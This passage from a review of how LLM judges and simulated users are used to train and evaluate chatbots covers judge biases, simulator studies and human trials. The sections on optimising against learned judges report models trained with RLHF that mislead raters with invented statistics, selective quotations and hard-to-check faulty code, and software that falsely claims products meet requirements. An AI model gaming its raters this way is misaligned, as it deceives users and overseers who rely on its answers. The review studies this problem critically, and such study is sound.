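Judge models differ in how much the order of two answers affects their verdicts, and in which position they favour. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the answers reversed 32% of verdicts from a language model with 1.7 billion parameters and 12 to 15% of those from the stronger MiniMax models. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared summaries in both orders. It picked the second summary shown under both orders 794 times, and the first summary shown under both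 orders once.

The newest judges are much less affected by the order of the answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports that five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly changed their verdicts when the answers were swapped.

Some measurements also exaggerate the bias. To save money, developers may read a judge's verdict from the first word it would write, even if it would normally begin with an explanation. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examined 924 pairs on which judges did not begin with a verdict. Forced first-word verdicts changed with the order on 89.7% of these pairs, compared with 47.5% for verdicts read from the full answer.

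The usual remedy for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie. This doubles the number of judgments but loses little information. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), judges were right on 47 to 51% of the pairs where their verdict changed, which is close to chance. On the pairs where it stayed the same, they were right 60 to 69% of the time, so removing position bias still left many errors.

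Another remedy is to score each conversation separately. On Züfle's easy pairs, one judge that listened to the recordings nearly always chose the first conversation when it compared the two directly, so it was right 50% of the time. When it scored the conversations one at a time, its scores put 93.6% of the pairs in the right order. The strongest judge of text did equally well with either method.

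### Length and tone

If the order is randomised, position bias favours no particular candidate and only adds noise to the search. Length bias is more dangerous because a search can make every candidate longer. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, adding harmless filler to answers produced a bias score of 0.55 for the smallest judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Choosing a stronger judge therefore helped a great deal, while majority votes among several copies of a judge helped little because the copies tended to make the same mistakes.

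Telling a judge to be fair has limited effect. Lukassen and colleagues instructed all their judges to ignore the order and length of the answers. They also tested eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. These models cost 37 times less than the 2026 language models, which makes them attractive for search, but all eight still changed verdicts when the order of the answers was reversed.

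Tone affected the judges even more. The researchers used pairs of correct answers, one clearer than the other, and a typical decision model chose the clearer one 99% of the time. When the clearer answer was cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, accuracy fell to 42%. A search that relied on such a judge might discard a chatbot for sounding sad, even if its answers were clearer.

In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), GPT-5.4 was too generous a judge, with a false positive rate of 43%. A one-sentence instruction to be conservative helped somewhat, raising its Cohen's kappa with human votes from 0.40 to 0.48 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Switching to GPT-5.5 raised kappa to 0.59, compared with 0.72 between human experts.

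### Self-preference

Language models used as judges often prefer their own answers, which is correct when those answers are better. Researchers therefore look for bias in cases where the judge's own answer is worse. Even then, the judge may choose wrongly because the question is too hard for it, rather than because it favors its own answer.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated confusion from self-preference. They measured how much probability a judge gave to its own inferior answer, then measured it again after replacing that answer with an equally inferior one from another model. They counted only the difference between the two measurements as self-preference. About half of the earlier findings they re-examined remained statistically significant.

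Their results for the Qwen2.5 models on general instructions were:

| Model size | Probability given to own inferior answer | Remaining self-preference |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) found less self-preference in larger models, and the middle column shows the same pattern. The correction reverses it. Larger models made fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors favoured the models themselves.

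Having the judge reason step by step before its verdict did little to reduce the bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias also persisted when judges scored answers against a written rubric, especially when they recognised an answer as their own.

A developer can choose a judge from a different model family. This matters most when the candidates are built on different language models, one of which is also the judge. If all the candidates use the same model, self-preference will raise their scores by similar amounts, although a search could still drift towards the judge's style.

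### What a transcript leaves out

A customer may stop asking a chatbot questions because she understands the returns policy or because she is too confused to continue, and the transcript can look the same in both cases. It may also not show whether she believed a promise the chatbot made.

The low correlations with participants' ratings fit this explanation but don't prove it, since a participant's rating also depends on mood and personal standards. Züfle and colleagues did not have outside readers rate the conversations between strangers, which would have shown whether a person could predict the participants' ratings better than the judges did.

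*Bridging HCI and AI Research for the Evaluation of Conversational SE Assistants* (2025) argues that language-model judges represent an "average user", and that describing a particular user to them can help. Developers can also train a judge on participants' own ratings, as Conforto-López, Estecha-Garitagoitia and colleagues (2026) did with conversations between real users and chatbots. Either method may help a judge interpret signs of confusion or distrust, but not if the customer showed none.

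Participants also don't know everything when they give their ratings. Georgila's participants rated the assistant after each task, Sanders's students did so after the conversation, and neither group was asked again later. A customer who is pleased with a promised refund may find out a week later that her purchase didn't qualify. The shop could send a second survey or count repeat complaints, but each score in the search would then take a week.

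## Systems trained with simulated users and then tried with people

Comparing simulated users with people shows how they differ, but not how much the differences harm software trained with simulated users. To measure that harm, researchers have to train the software and then let people use it. Few have done this, and most of them tested one simulated user at a time. Suh, Raj and colleagues trained copies of the same assistant with different simulated users and asked people which copy they preferred (*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, 2026).

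### Training one assistant with four kinds of user

Every copy started as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model with 3 billion parameters. The researchers built four simulated users from a 14-billion-parameter model of the same family:

- The *plain role-player* writes all the user's messages from a prompt and a short summary of what a real user wanted. The prompt tells it to be vague at first and to make occasional mistakes.
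- The *role-player with real openings* starts each conversation with a real user's message from WildChat and writes the rest itself.
- The *role-player with personas* also uses real openings, but may be told to act impatient, misspell about one word in five, or ask side questions that the assistant can't answer.
- The *fine-tuned simulator* also uses real openings. The researchers trained it on what users wrote in 268,636 WildChat conversations, much as Naous and colleagues had trained UserLM.

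In each training step, the assistant held five conversations about each of 64 user goals, with up to five user messages in each conversation. Two language models then scored every conversation for helpfulness from 0 to 10, and the reward was the average of their scores. The judges received a summary of the user's goal, but the assistant had to work out the goal from the messages.

The training reinforced replies from conversations that scored above the average for their group of five. All five conversations used the same persona. Otherwise, good replies to an impatient user might have scored lower than mediocre replies to a patient one.

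A training run of about 300 steps produced some 96,000 conversations. The run took three days on eight graphics processors, while people would have needed 16,000 hours at ten minutes per conversation. Suh and colleagues kept the version of the assistant from when its reward on separate conversations began to level off, which also limits how far it can adapt to the judges' errors.

The judges, their instructions and the learning method were the same in every run, so differences between the trained assistants should come from the simulated users, though they could also come from luck because each setting was run only once. Luck probably doesn't explain the overall pattern, since the researchers repeated the experiment with an assistant half the size and got the same ranking on an automatic test.

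### The trial with 283 people

Each participant wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. They first chose a topic from a list and answered some questions about it, so that they would have a purpose of their own. After every message, they saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side, picked the better one and explained why. The conversation continued from the chosen reply for at least five turns.

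People compared three assistants in pairs: the untrained assistant, the one trained with the plain role-player, and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. At least 90 participants judged each pair, and a tie counted as half a win.

| Assistant | Compared with | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with plain role-player | Untrained | 50.6% | 46.5 to 54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator | Untrained | 58.1% | 54.3 to 61.8% |
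| Trained with fine-tuned simulator | Trained with plain role-player | 57.3% | 53.4 to 61.1% |

Training with the plain role-player therefore produced no detectable improvement, although a small one is possible. Training with the fine-tuned simulator helped, but people still preferred the other assistant's reply about four times in ten.

Participants often said the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator gave replies that were personal and attentive to context, but some found them too long or too literary. They liked the thoroughness of the assistant trained with the plain role-player, but complained that it was stiff and used too many bullet points. The untrained assistant was concise, which suited short pieces, but it sometimes lost track of earlier details.

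The trial's format may have hidden some benefits of training. If one assistant asks who the blog post is for, and the participant chooses that reply and answers, both assistants can use the answer in the next turn. The one that asked then gains no further advantage. A trial in which each person talks with only one assistant would measure the full benefit of asking.

### Real openings, personas and larger models

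The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from fine-tuning, because the plain role-player also lacked real opening messages. Suh and colleagues separated the two effects on WildBench, a set of 1,024 conversations between people and chatbots, not used in training. The assistant writes the next reply in each conversation, and three language models that were not judges in training check it against about eleven requirements.

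| Simulated user in training | Requirements met | Win rate against untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | |
| Plain role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-player with real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-player with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Real openings account for 3.0 of the 7.9 percentage points between the assistant trained with the plain role-player and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. Personas added only 1.1 points, and the assistant trained with them won 51.0% of comparisons with the one trained without them, which could easily be chance. The fine-tuned simulator still produced the best assistant when the role-player had both improvements. Its advantage in the human trial would probably have been smaller if it had been compared with this improved role-player.

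Training with the more realistic simulated user worked clearly better for open-ended tasks. In creative writing, the assistant trained this way met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements than the one trained with the plain role-player, but in mathematics and programming the difference was not significant. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in these subjects depends mostly on whether the assistant can solve the problem, which talking with a more realistic user doesn't teach. The people in the trial did only writing tasks, and they might have noticed less of a difference if they had asked for help with code.

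When the researchers replaced the 14-billion-parameter model behind the persona version of the role-player with newer, more capable Qwen3 models, neither of the resulting assistants was significantly better than the original. The original assistant met 57.7% of the requirements, compared with 57.5% for the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 59.2% for the one trained with the 32-billion-parameter model. The larger Qwen3 model produced a slightly better assistant than the smaller one, with a win rate of 53.3% and a margin of error of 2.7 points.

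Fine-tuned simulators gained more from size than role-playing ones. The share of requirements met was 60.7% with a 7-billion-parameter simulator, 61.5% with 14 billion and 64.8% with 32 billion. Only the improvement from 14 to 32 billion was significant. The larger simulators also predicted real users' messages better, as perplexity fell from 4.85 for the smallest to 4.01 for the largest. A larger role-playing simulator may write more fluently, but that doesn't make it more like the people who use chatbots.

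These experiments covered only English conversations and assistants with up to 3 billion parameters. All the assistants and simulated users were Qwen models, as was one of the two judges used in training. A large commercial assistant already handles vague or impatient users better than a small model, so it might gain less from the same training.

### How well other simulated users predicted the trial

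Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulated users other than its own. They included a second fine-tuned simulator, trained on later WildChat conversations, which no assistant had met in training. The same two judges scored the conversations, here on a scale from 0 to 100:

| User in the test | Untrained | Trained with plain role-player | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
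|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the plain role-player looks as good as the one trained with a fine-tuned simulator when both are tested with the plain role-player, but it scores nearly ten points lower when they are tested with either fine-tuned simulator. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator does well with every user, much as the booking systems trained with the two better simulated callers did in 2005.

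The researchers conclude that cross-simulator tests can be a practical substitute for trials with people. The test did predict which of the two trained assistants people would prefer, but it also showed a large improvement that people didn't notice. The assistant trained with the plain role-player gained 20.0 points with that simulated user and still gained 12.0 with the fine-tuned one, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant in only 50.6% of comparisons.

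The judges could explain some of the discrepancy, because the same two language models supplied the reward in training and the scores in the cross-simulator test. If they overrate long, tidy replies, changing the simulated user won't remove the error. On WildBench, where other judges did the scoring, training with the plain role-player brought only a small gain. The tasks may also explain some of the discrepancy, since the cross-simulator test covered all kinds of requests. A developer who uses such a test should change the judge as well as the simulated user, and still have people compare the top-scoring model with the untrained version.

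### A role-player that did help

Suh's team took the prompt for their plain role-player from *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study in which training with a role-played user did help people. Wu's team wanted an assistant that asks about unclear requests instead of guessing. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, with GPT-4o-mini simulating the user.

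A clarifying question makes a poor final answer but can lead to a better one later. To measure this, the researchers had the simulated user and the assistant continue the conversation for a few turns after each possible reply. They then scored the whole conversation:

reward = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + interactivity

Length is the number of words, or pieces of words, that the user has to read and write, and λ sets the penalty for each. A language model scores interactivity from 0 to 1. A reply's reward is the average over its simulated continuations.

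In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. The untrained assistant writes a program that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user did not request. The trained assistant first asks what the user wants. A judge that considers only the immediate reply rates the untrained assistant's program higher, but the question gets a much higher reward when the simulation continues for two turns, because the user's answer leads to a correct program.

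In the human trial, 201 people each wrote a document with one of three assistants: the untrained model, the same model with a prompt telling it to ask questions, or the trained model. The conversations lasted at least eight exchanges. Of the people who used the trained model, 56.9% rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39.3% of those who used the untrained model. They also took 10.4% less time than people with the untrained model and 15.6% less than those with the prompted model, which often asked unnecessary questions.

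Wu and colleagues report a 17.6% increase in user satisfaction. This seems to be the 17.6 percentage point rise in the share of top ratings for the document, from 39.3% to 56.9%. The average rating must have risen by much less, since 88.5% of the people with the untrained assistant already rated their document 8 or higher.

This trial shows that a role-played user can be good enough to train an assistant that people like better. It doesn't contradict Suh's result, because the two studies used different methods. Wu's reward favoured interactivity and brevity, while Suh's judges scored only helpfulness. Wu's simulated users also worked on documents based on real articles, which is close to what the participants later did, whereas Suh's assistants trained on general chats. Each of Wu's participants used a single assistant throughout, so a good question could improve the rest of the conversation.

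Wu and colleagues didn't train a second assistant with a more realistic simulated user, so the improvement may have come more from the reward than from the simulated user. Their result suggests that a developer without logged conversations can still benefit from simulation, particularly when the aim is a specific habit that a cooperative simulated user can reward. Suh's result suggests that the same developer would do better with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' conversations, if enough were available.

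### A simulated user from 21 recorded sessions

Long before chatbots, researchers trained a system with a simulated user fitted to human data and tried it with people. Rieser and Lemon (2011), in *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*, wanted to develop a music player for cars without first building a working prototype. They had six hidden operators play the part of the system while 21 people used it in a driving simulator. The player had to learn when to stop asking questions and present the songs it had found, and whether to read them out or show them on a screen.

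The recordings were too few to show how people respond in every situation. A quarter of the possible combinations of a system act and a user's reaction never occurred, so a bigram model would have given them a probability of zero. Rieser and Lemon therefore grouped similar system acts and pooled the reactions to them. For example, they pooled reactions to "Did you say Björk?" with reactions to a request to repeat. The simulated user could then respond to either act in any way people had responded to the other.

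The researchers trained the player on about 20,000 simulated dialogues, with a reward fitted to the participants' ratings. They compared it with a strategy that copied the average behaviour of the hidden operators. Seventeen people then used both versions for a total of 204 dialogues. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained version 5.5 for ease of use and the copied strategy 4.8. They were also more willing to use the trained version again (4.7 compared with 3.9).

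The copied strategy was a rather weak baseline. It showed a list on the screen whenever it found four or more songs, however long the list was, and once displayed 283 songs in simulation. A designer could have fixed this with a limit on list length. The researchers also report that the trained version earned almost 18 times more reward with people, but the copied strategy's reward was negative, so the ratio has no clear meaning.

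The researchers had tested both versions with a second simulated user before the trial, so the results can be compared:

| Average per dialogue | Copied strategy | Trained version | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| System turns, simulated users | 8.4 | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| System turns, people | 5.9 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| Songs on the screen, simulated users | 61 | 11 | 50 |
| Songs on the screen, people | 52 | 9 | 43 |

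The trained version needed fewer turns than the copied strategy both in simulation and with people, but the difference was three times as large in simulation. Rieser and Lemon found that people tended to start with the most specific thing they knew, such as the song's title, whereas the simulated user mostly supplied whatever the system asked for. This affected the copied strategy more because it asked more questions. If the trained version had needed half a turn more than the copied strategy with people, the simulation might still have ranked it first.

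### Realistic customers and useful training partners

UserLM had a lower User-Sim Index than many prompted language models when it played τ-bench customers, yet a very similar simulator was the best one to train with in Suh's experiments. UserLM has 8 billion parameters, while Suh's main simulator has 14 billion, and no study has measured both the index and the training results for the same simulator.

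The tasks probably explain most of the difference. Suh and colleagues expect their simulator to struggle with τ-bench's long, detailed instructions because they trained it to work from the conversation so far and a short summary of the user's aim. A simulated user who forgets a detail or changes direction in an open chat still gives the assistant something realistic to respond to, but the same lapse in a customer-service task can make the task impossible to complete.

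The fine-tuned simulator was also more realistic on open chats. It matched people better in message length, spelling errors, punctuation and the meaning of what they wrote next. It usually ended the conversation when the real user had, which the role-players almost never did. So realism and usefulness do not conflict here if both are measured on the kind of conversation used in training.

Suh and colleagues compared nine measures of a simulator's realism with the quality of the assistants trained with it. Similarity in meaning, message length and stopping point roughly agreed with the assistants' ranking on WildBench, but average word length and capitalisation did not. An index that weights many such measures equally could therefore favour a simulator with the right surface style over one that trains a better assistant.

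Variety is another possible explanation. A simulator used to estimate how often an agent will succeed must get the average right. One used for training must also produce the less common behaviour that the agent should learn to handle, and producing it too often may do no harm. Rieser and Lemon applied this principle by training their music player with the more varied of two simulated users and testing it with the more accurate one. They cite a 2007 study in which random simulated users worked better for training than more accurate ones that left out too much of what people do. However, their own two simulators were almost equally close to the recordings, so their trial provides little evidence about the trade-off between variety and accuracy.

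The clearest evidence that an inaccurate model of people can be useful comes from a cooking game. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), a person and a program each control one of two cooks who share a kitchen. The cooks must put three onions in a pot, wait, and serve the soup on a plate. Software trained with copies of itself played as if its partner would make the best move. If the pot still needed an onion and the human went for a plate, the software might go for a plate too, and nobody would fetch the onion.

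Carroll and colleagues fitted a simulated player to about 16 recorded games between people in each of five kitchens in a cooking game. In most kitchens, software trained with this player scored higher with real people than software trained with copies of itself, though the advantage was smaller than in simulation. The simulated player predicted these people's moves much less accurately than those of a second simulated player. It also sometimes repeated the same action until a rule made it take a random one, but it was still a better training partner than a simulated player that cooked perfectly.

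An inaccurate model can also do harm if the software relies on its exact predictions. The researchers tested a planner that chose its best moves assuming its partner would do exactly what the simulated player predicted. With the second simulated player as its partner, the planner could get stuck and score very poorly.

Later work on the game supports the case for variety. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared recorded human games with those of such simulated players, which didn't cover the full range of human play. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), no trial participant stuck to a single convention for sharing the work, so software able to follow several could cope better.

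But the variety a designer invents may not match the variety people show. Suh's personas made the role-player impatient, careless or distracted, and hardly improved the assistant. Fine-tuning produced a wider range of behaviour in proportions learned from real users, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of realism. Testing an equally varied but less realistic simulator would help separate them.

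The shop with the cracked kettle should do better with a simulator fine-tuned on conversations with its own customers than with one trained on WildChat. But researchers have not yet trained a customer-service agent with such a simulator and compared it, in a trial with people, to an agent trained with a role-player.

### Learning without a simulated user

Some systems can learn from recorded conversations alone. NJFun, an early telephone system for finding things to do in New Jersey, made random choices at certain points in its calls with people, such as whether to confirm what it had heard. The developers then calculated which choices had led to the best results. *Evaluating Effectiveness and Portability of Reinforcement Learned Dialogue Strategies with Real Users* (Lemon, Georgila and Henderson, 2006) describes a test with 21 people in which the share of completed tasks rose from 52% with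 random choices to 64% with the learned ones. The increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The improvement came from people's third to sixth tasks. On their first two, they did slightly worse with the learned choices, though not significantly. NJFun did not need a simulated user because it tracked only a few facts about each call and learned only a few decisions, so a modest number of calls covered most of the possibilities. The number of calls needed grows quickly as a system has more decisions to learn.

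Lemon and colleagues trained a new policy to make a much larger set of decisions, using recorded dialogues between people and several flight-booking systems. They also fitted simulated users to these recordings, but used the simulated users only to test the policy. To adapt the policy to a tourist-information system, they matched the items in the two tasks, so that a question about the destination became a question about the type of food.

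Eighteen people held 180 dialogues, half with the learned policy and half with one the researchers had written by hand. The people believed they had found what they were looking for in 81.8% of dialogues with the learned policy and 67.6% with the hand-written one. Dialogues averaged 11.6 turns with the learned policy and 14.9 with the hand-written one. People were about equally satisfied with both.

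The learned policy confirmed less often and could move on when it failed to understand an answer. The hand-written policy kept returning to the missing item, which held up the dialogue if the system had trouble recognising the person's speech. Skipping a question did little harm here because the database held only six hotels, six bars and six restaurants, so the system could show them all. With hundreds of restaurants, skipping questions could be a serious fault.

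The researchers say the trial agrees with their simulated test, in which the learned policy earned 37% more reward than the best of the flight-booking systems. With people, they report that it earned 24% more than the hand-written policy, though their published averages for completion and length imply about 33%. The learned policy did better in both tests, but the tests used different tasks and competitors, so comparing the percentages can't show how accurate the simulation was.

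Recordings are less useful for finding a new strategy because they contain only moves that somebody has already tried. In Rieser and Lemon's recordings, the hidden operators often showed too many songs or waited too long to show any. Copying the operators would have reproduced these faults. With the simulated user, the player could try strategies that no operator had used consistently.

Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant on single replies, without a simulated user. The assistant read the beginning of a real WildChat conversation and wrote only the next reply, which the same judges scored. On WildBench, this assistant met 61.0% of requirements, almost the same as the 61.5% for the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator, and it beat the assistant trained with personas in 57.9% of comparisons.

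This method has an advantage on WildBench, which also asks for a single reply to a real conversation. When the assistants held whole conversations with simulated users, the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher out of 100, depending on the user. People have not compared the two assistants. A developer with enough logs to fine-tune a simulator could therefore try the simpler method first, and add simulated conversations if the assistant needs to learn moves that help only later in a conversation, such as asking a question.

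Suh and colleagues also propose a compromise, which they haven't yet tested at every stage of a conversation. Training would start from a random point in a real conversation, and the simulated user would continue for only one or two turns. The simulator would have less chance to drift from what people do, but the assistant would learn less about the long-term effects of its replies. The recorded conversations would also gradually become outdated, because they contain people's responses to older assistants. The researchers suggest periodically collecting new conversations with the trained assistant and retraining the simulator on them.

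## Systems trained on learned judges and then tried with people

To find out whether a learned judge is good enough to train with, researchers fit it to human ratings, optimise software against its scores, and then have people rate the results. The best studies also check an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether an answer was correct.

A study of this kind can separate the judge's score, people's approval of the system, and the system's benefit to them. Suppose the online shop optimises its chatbot against a learned judge, and the new version begins to promise every refund by Friday, although refunds take three weeks. The judge's score and customers' ratings both rise, so customers approve of the chatbot more, but the promise brings them no benefit. New customer ratings would show if the judge had predicted their approval wrongly, but would not reveal the false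 promise, because customers give their ratings before Friday.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had people assess software after different amounts of optimisation, two years before Gao's team replaced people with a gold judge. The software summarised posts from the discussion site Reddit in fewer than 48 tokens. Paid raters compared summaries of the same post, eventually making 64,832 comparisons, and the researchers trained judges to predict their choices. They then used reinforcement learning to make the software's summaries score higher with the judge, adding a KL penalty to keep the software near its original behaviour.

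The researchers took unusual care over the ratings. They trained the raters, answered their questions in a chat room, and dismissed those who did worst. On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

Moderate optimisation against a learned judge worked well. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those by the posts' authors 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size that had only learned to imitate the authors. Raters also found the summaries of models trained on the judge more accurate and more complete than those of models trained by imitation. They could check accuracy and completeness by reading a short post, so their approval was probably a fair guide to how useful the summaries were.

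To see how far they could push the optimisation, the researchers trained a series of models against an earlier judge, each with a different KL penalty. People's approval of the summaries at first rose with the judge's score, then fell as the score kept rising. The paper shows the turning point on a graph but doesn't give a figure. The two final models, trained with later judges, had a KL of 14 and 18 from their starting models. At a KL of 250, a model trained against the earlier judge wrote long, poor summaries full of quirks, though they still conveyed the rough gist of the post.

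Some of the judges' errors would have been easy to exploit. About two-thirds of the posts concerned relationships, and the people who wrote them often wanted advice. The researchers took good summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. A judge with 1.3 billion parameters scored the altered version higher 66% of the time, so a search could have raised its score by ending every summary with that question. A judge with 6.7 billion parameters did so only about a quarter of the time, but it was biased towards longer summaries. When somebody improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but this judge scored it higher less than two-thirds of the time.

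Optimisation also made the judge's task harder. The larger judge agreed with individual raters on 70% of pairs of summaries written by a model trained by imitation, but on 62% of pairs written by a model trained against a judge. Agreement between raters also fell, from 71% to about 60%. The summaries had therefore probably become more alike, and the judge may not have become much worse.

Even so, the learned judges were far better targets than ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference text. In best-of-n selection from up to 2,048 summaries, people's approval peaked sooner and much lower with ROUGE. As in Gao's experiments, reinforcement learning changed the software more than best-of-n did to reach the same score from the judge, but people found the two methods' summaries about equally good.

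### Convincing wrong answers

Checking a summary of a short post takes little time. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses two tasks that take longer to check and for which the researchers know the right answer.

In the first task, the software chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage, but few people could read all of it in that time, so they had to search it or rely on the argument. In the second task, the software wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests.

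The researchers trained language models with 7 billion parameters against three judges. For the questions, they fitted one judge to choices between chatbots' replies on the website Chatbot Arena and another to ratings of similar answers and arguments. They had too few ratings of programs to fit a third, so they used a rule instead. People in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the rule approved any program that passed the two simplest official tests.

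| Judge used in training | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, fitted to Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, fitted to similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

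The last column covers only the cases that the software got wrong both before and after training.

Correctness barely improved with any of the judges. With the second judge, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, compared with 50% if they had guessed.

The trained software supported wrong answers with invented statistics or selective quotations, and contradicted itself less often than before training. Its programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which faulty programs often passed. In one case, its program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its mistake was easier to spot.

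Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. The training method wasn't to blame either, because when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, the software became more accurate and its remaining errors misled people far less often. However, the programming result depends on only ten raters and narrowly reaches statistical significance.

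### Copying a rater's mistakes

The rule for programs agreed with a rater almost as closely as another rater did. The correlation was 0.59 between the rule's verdicts and a rater's, and 0.63 between two raters' verdicts. But a rule that perfectly copied a hurried rater would also approve the faulty programs that the rater approves.

Suppose the software is right in a share c of cases, and raters approve a share a of its right answers and a share f of its wrong ones. Then

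approval = c × a + (1 − c) × f

If a system is right 50% of the time, and raters approve 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, its approval rate is 65%. A candidate that is right 60% of the time would raise approval to 70%. A candidate that is no more accurate than the original, but persuasive enough that raters approve 60% of its wrong answers, would raise approval to 75%. A search that uses a perfect copy of these raters will therefore keep the more persuasive candidate. After that, each additional percentage point of right answers will add only 0.3 points of approval, instead of 0.5, so the search will gain less from improving accuracy.

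Averaging many hurried raters would help only if they made different mistakes. Wen and colleagues warn that a developer who reads a few samples may also miss the problem, because they can fall for the same arguments.

Giving raters more time should reduce their mistakes, but that may not be enough. The second judge in the table learned from people who had no time limit, and the software trained against it still misled raters. The judge may have learned to reward arguments that merely resembled the ones those people accepted. The study can't settle this because all of its own raters had a time limit.

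Developers can also ask for ratings later, when people know how things turned out. *RLHS* (2025) reports an experiment in a simulated marketplace, where training on immediate feedback steadily raised customers' satisfaction while the real value they received fell and eventually became negative. The software had learned to claim falsely that products met customers' requirements, such as 8K resolution. When customers saw the simulated consequences before giving feedback, the software became more truthful and more useful. A simulation like this would save the shop from waiting three weeks to learn that a refund hadn't arrived, but only if it predicted this correctly.

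### A rule that won real votes

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) looked for a popular rule for sharing money in an online investment game. People experienced the consequences of a rule before judging it. Four players receive coins in each round. One always receives 10, and the other three each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10. Each player decides how many coins to put into a common fund, which grows by 60% before the rule divides it among the players.

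Suppose one player has 10 coins, three others have 2 each, and everyone contributes everything. The fund grows from 16 coins to 25.6, and equal shares would give each player 6.4. The richest player would have done better to keep the 10 coins, and contributions did decline under this rule. If players instead get back their own contribution plus 60%, the richest receives 16 coins and the others 3.2 each. This rule encourages everyone to contribute but widens the gap between the richest player and the others.

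The researchers trained neural networks on about 4,000 recorded sessions to imitate how people played and voted. Each network was both a simulated user and a simulated judge. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to search for the rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players. People tried the resulting rules. The researchers used the new recordings to improve the simulated players, then repeated the search.

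In the final trials, new participants played ten rounds for real money under each of two rules and voted for the one they wanted to use in the last rounds:

| Rival rule | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| Shares in proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Shares in proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 54.5% |
| Rule designed with selfish simulated players | 57.2% |
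| Shares decided by trained people | 63.3% |

The simulated players had correctly predicted that the third rule would be the most popular of the three traditional ones. In the most unequal games, the learned rule got only 47.4% of the votes when matched against the third rule, which is not reliably different from a tie.

The fourth comparison tests the value of human data, because the two rules came from the same method but different simulated players. The selfish players had learned to maximise their own winnings rather than to imitate people. In unequal games, the rule designed with them paid out mostly to the three poorer players, who could outvote the richest. Real people in the richest player's position soon stopped contributing, so the poorer players lost too. When everyone started with the same amount, the two rules were about equally popular.

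The learned rule also favoured poorer players, but returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins. When players started with equal coins, it gave generous players more than their proportionate share. *Deep mechanism design*, a later paper, suggests that this helped people learn sooner that contributing pays.

These votes were easier to predict than opinions of a chatbot because players made only numerical choices in a short game, the researchers had thousands of recordings of it, and they could update the simulation when new rules changed how people played. Players had also seen what each rule earned them before they voted, so their approval was close to a measure of how much they benefited. Even so, Koster and colleagues point out that a rule can win a majority by treating a minority badly.

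### A judge that predicts persuasion

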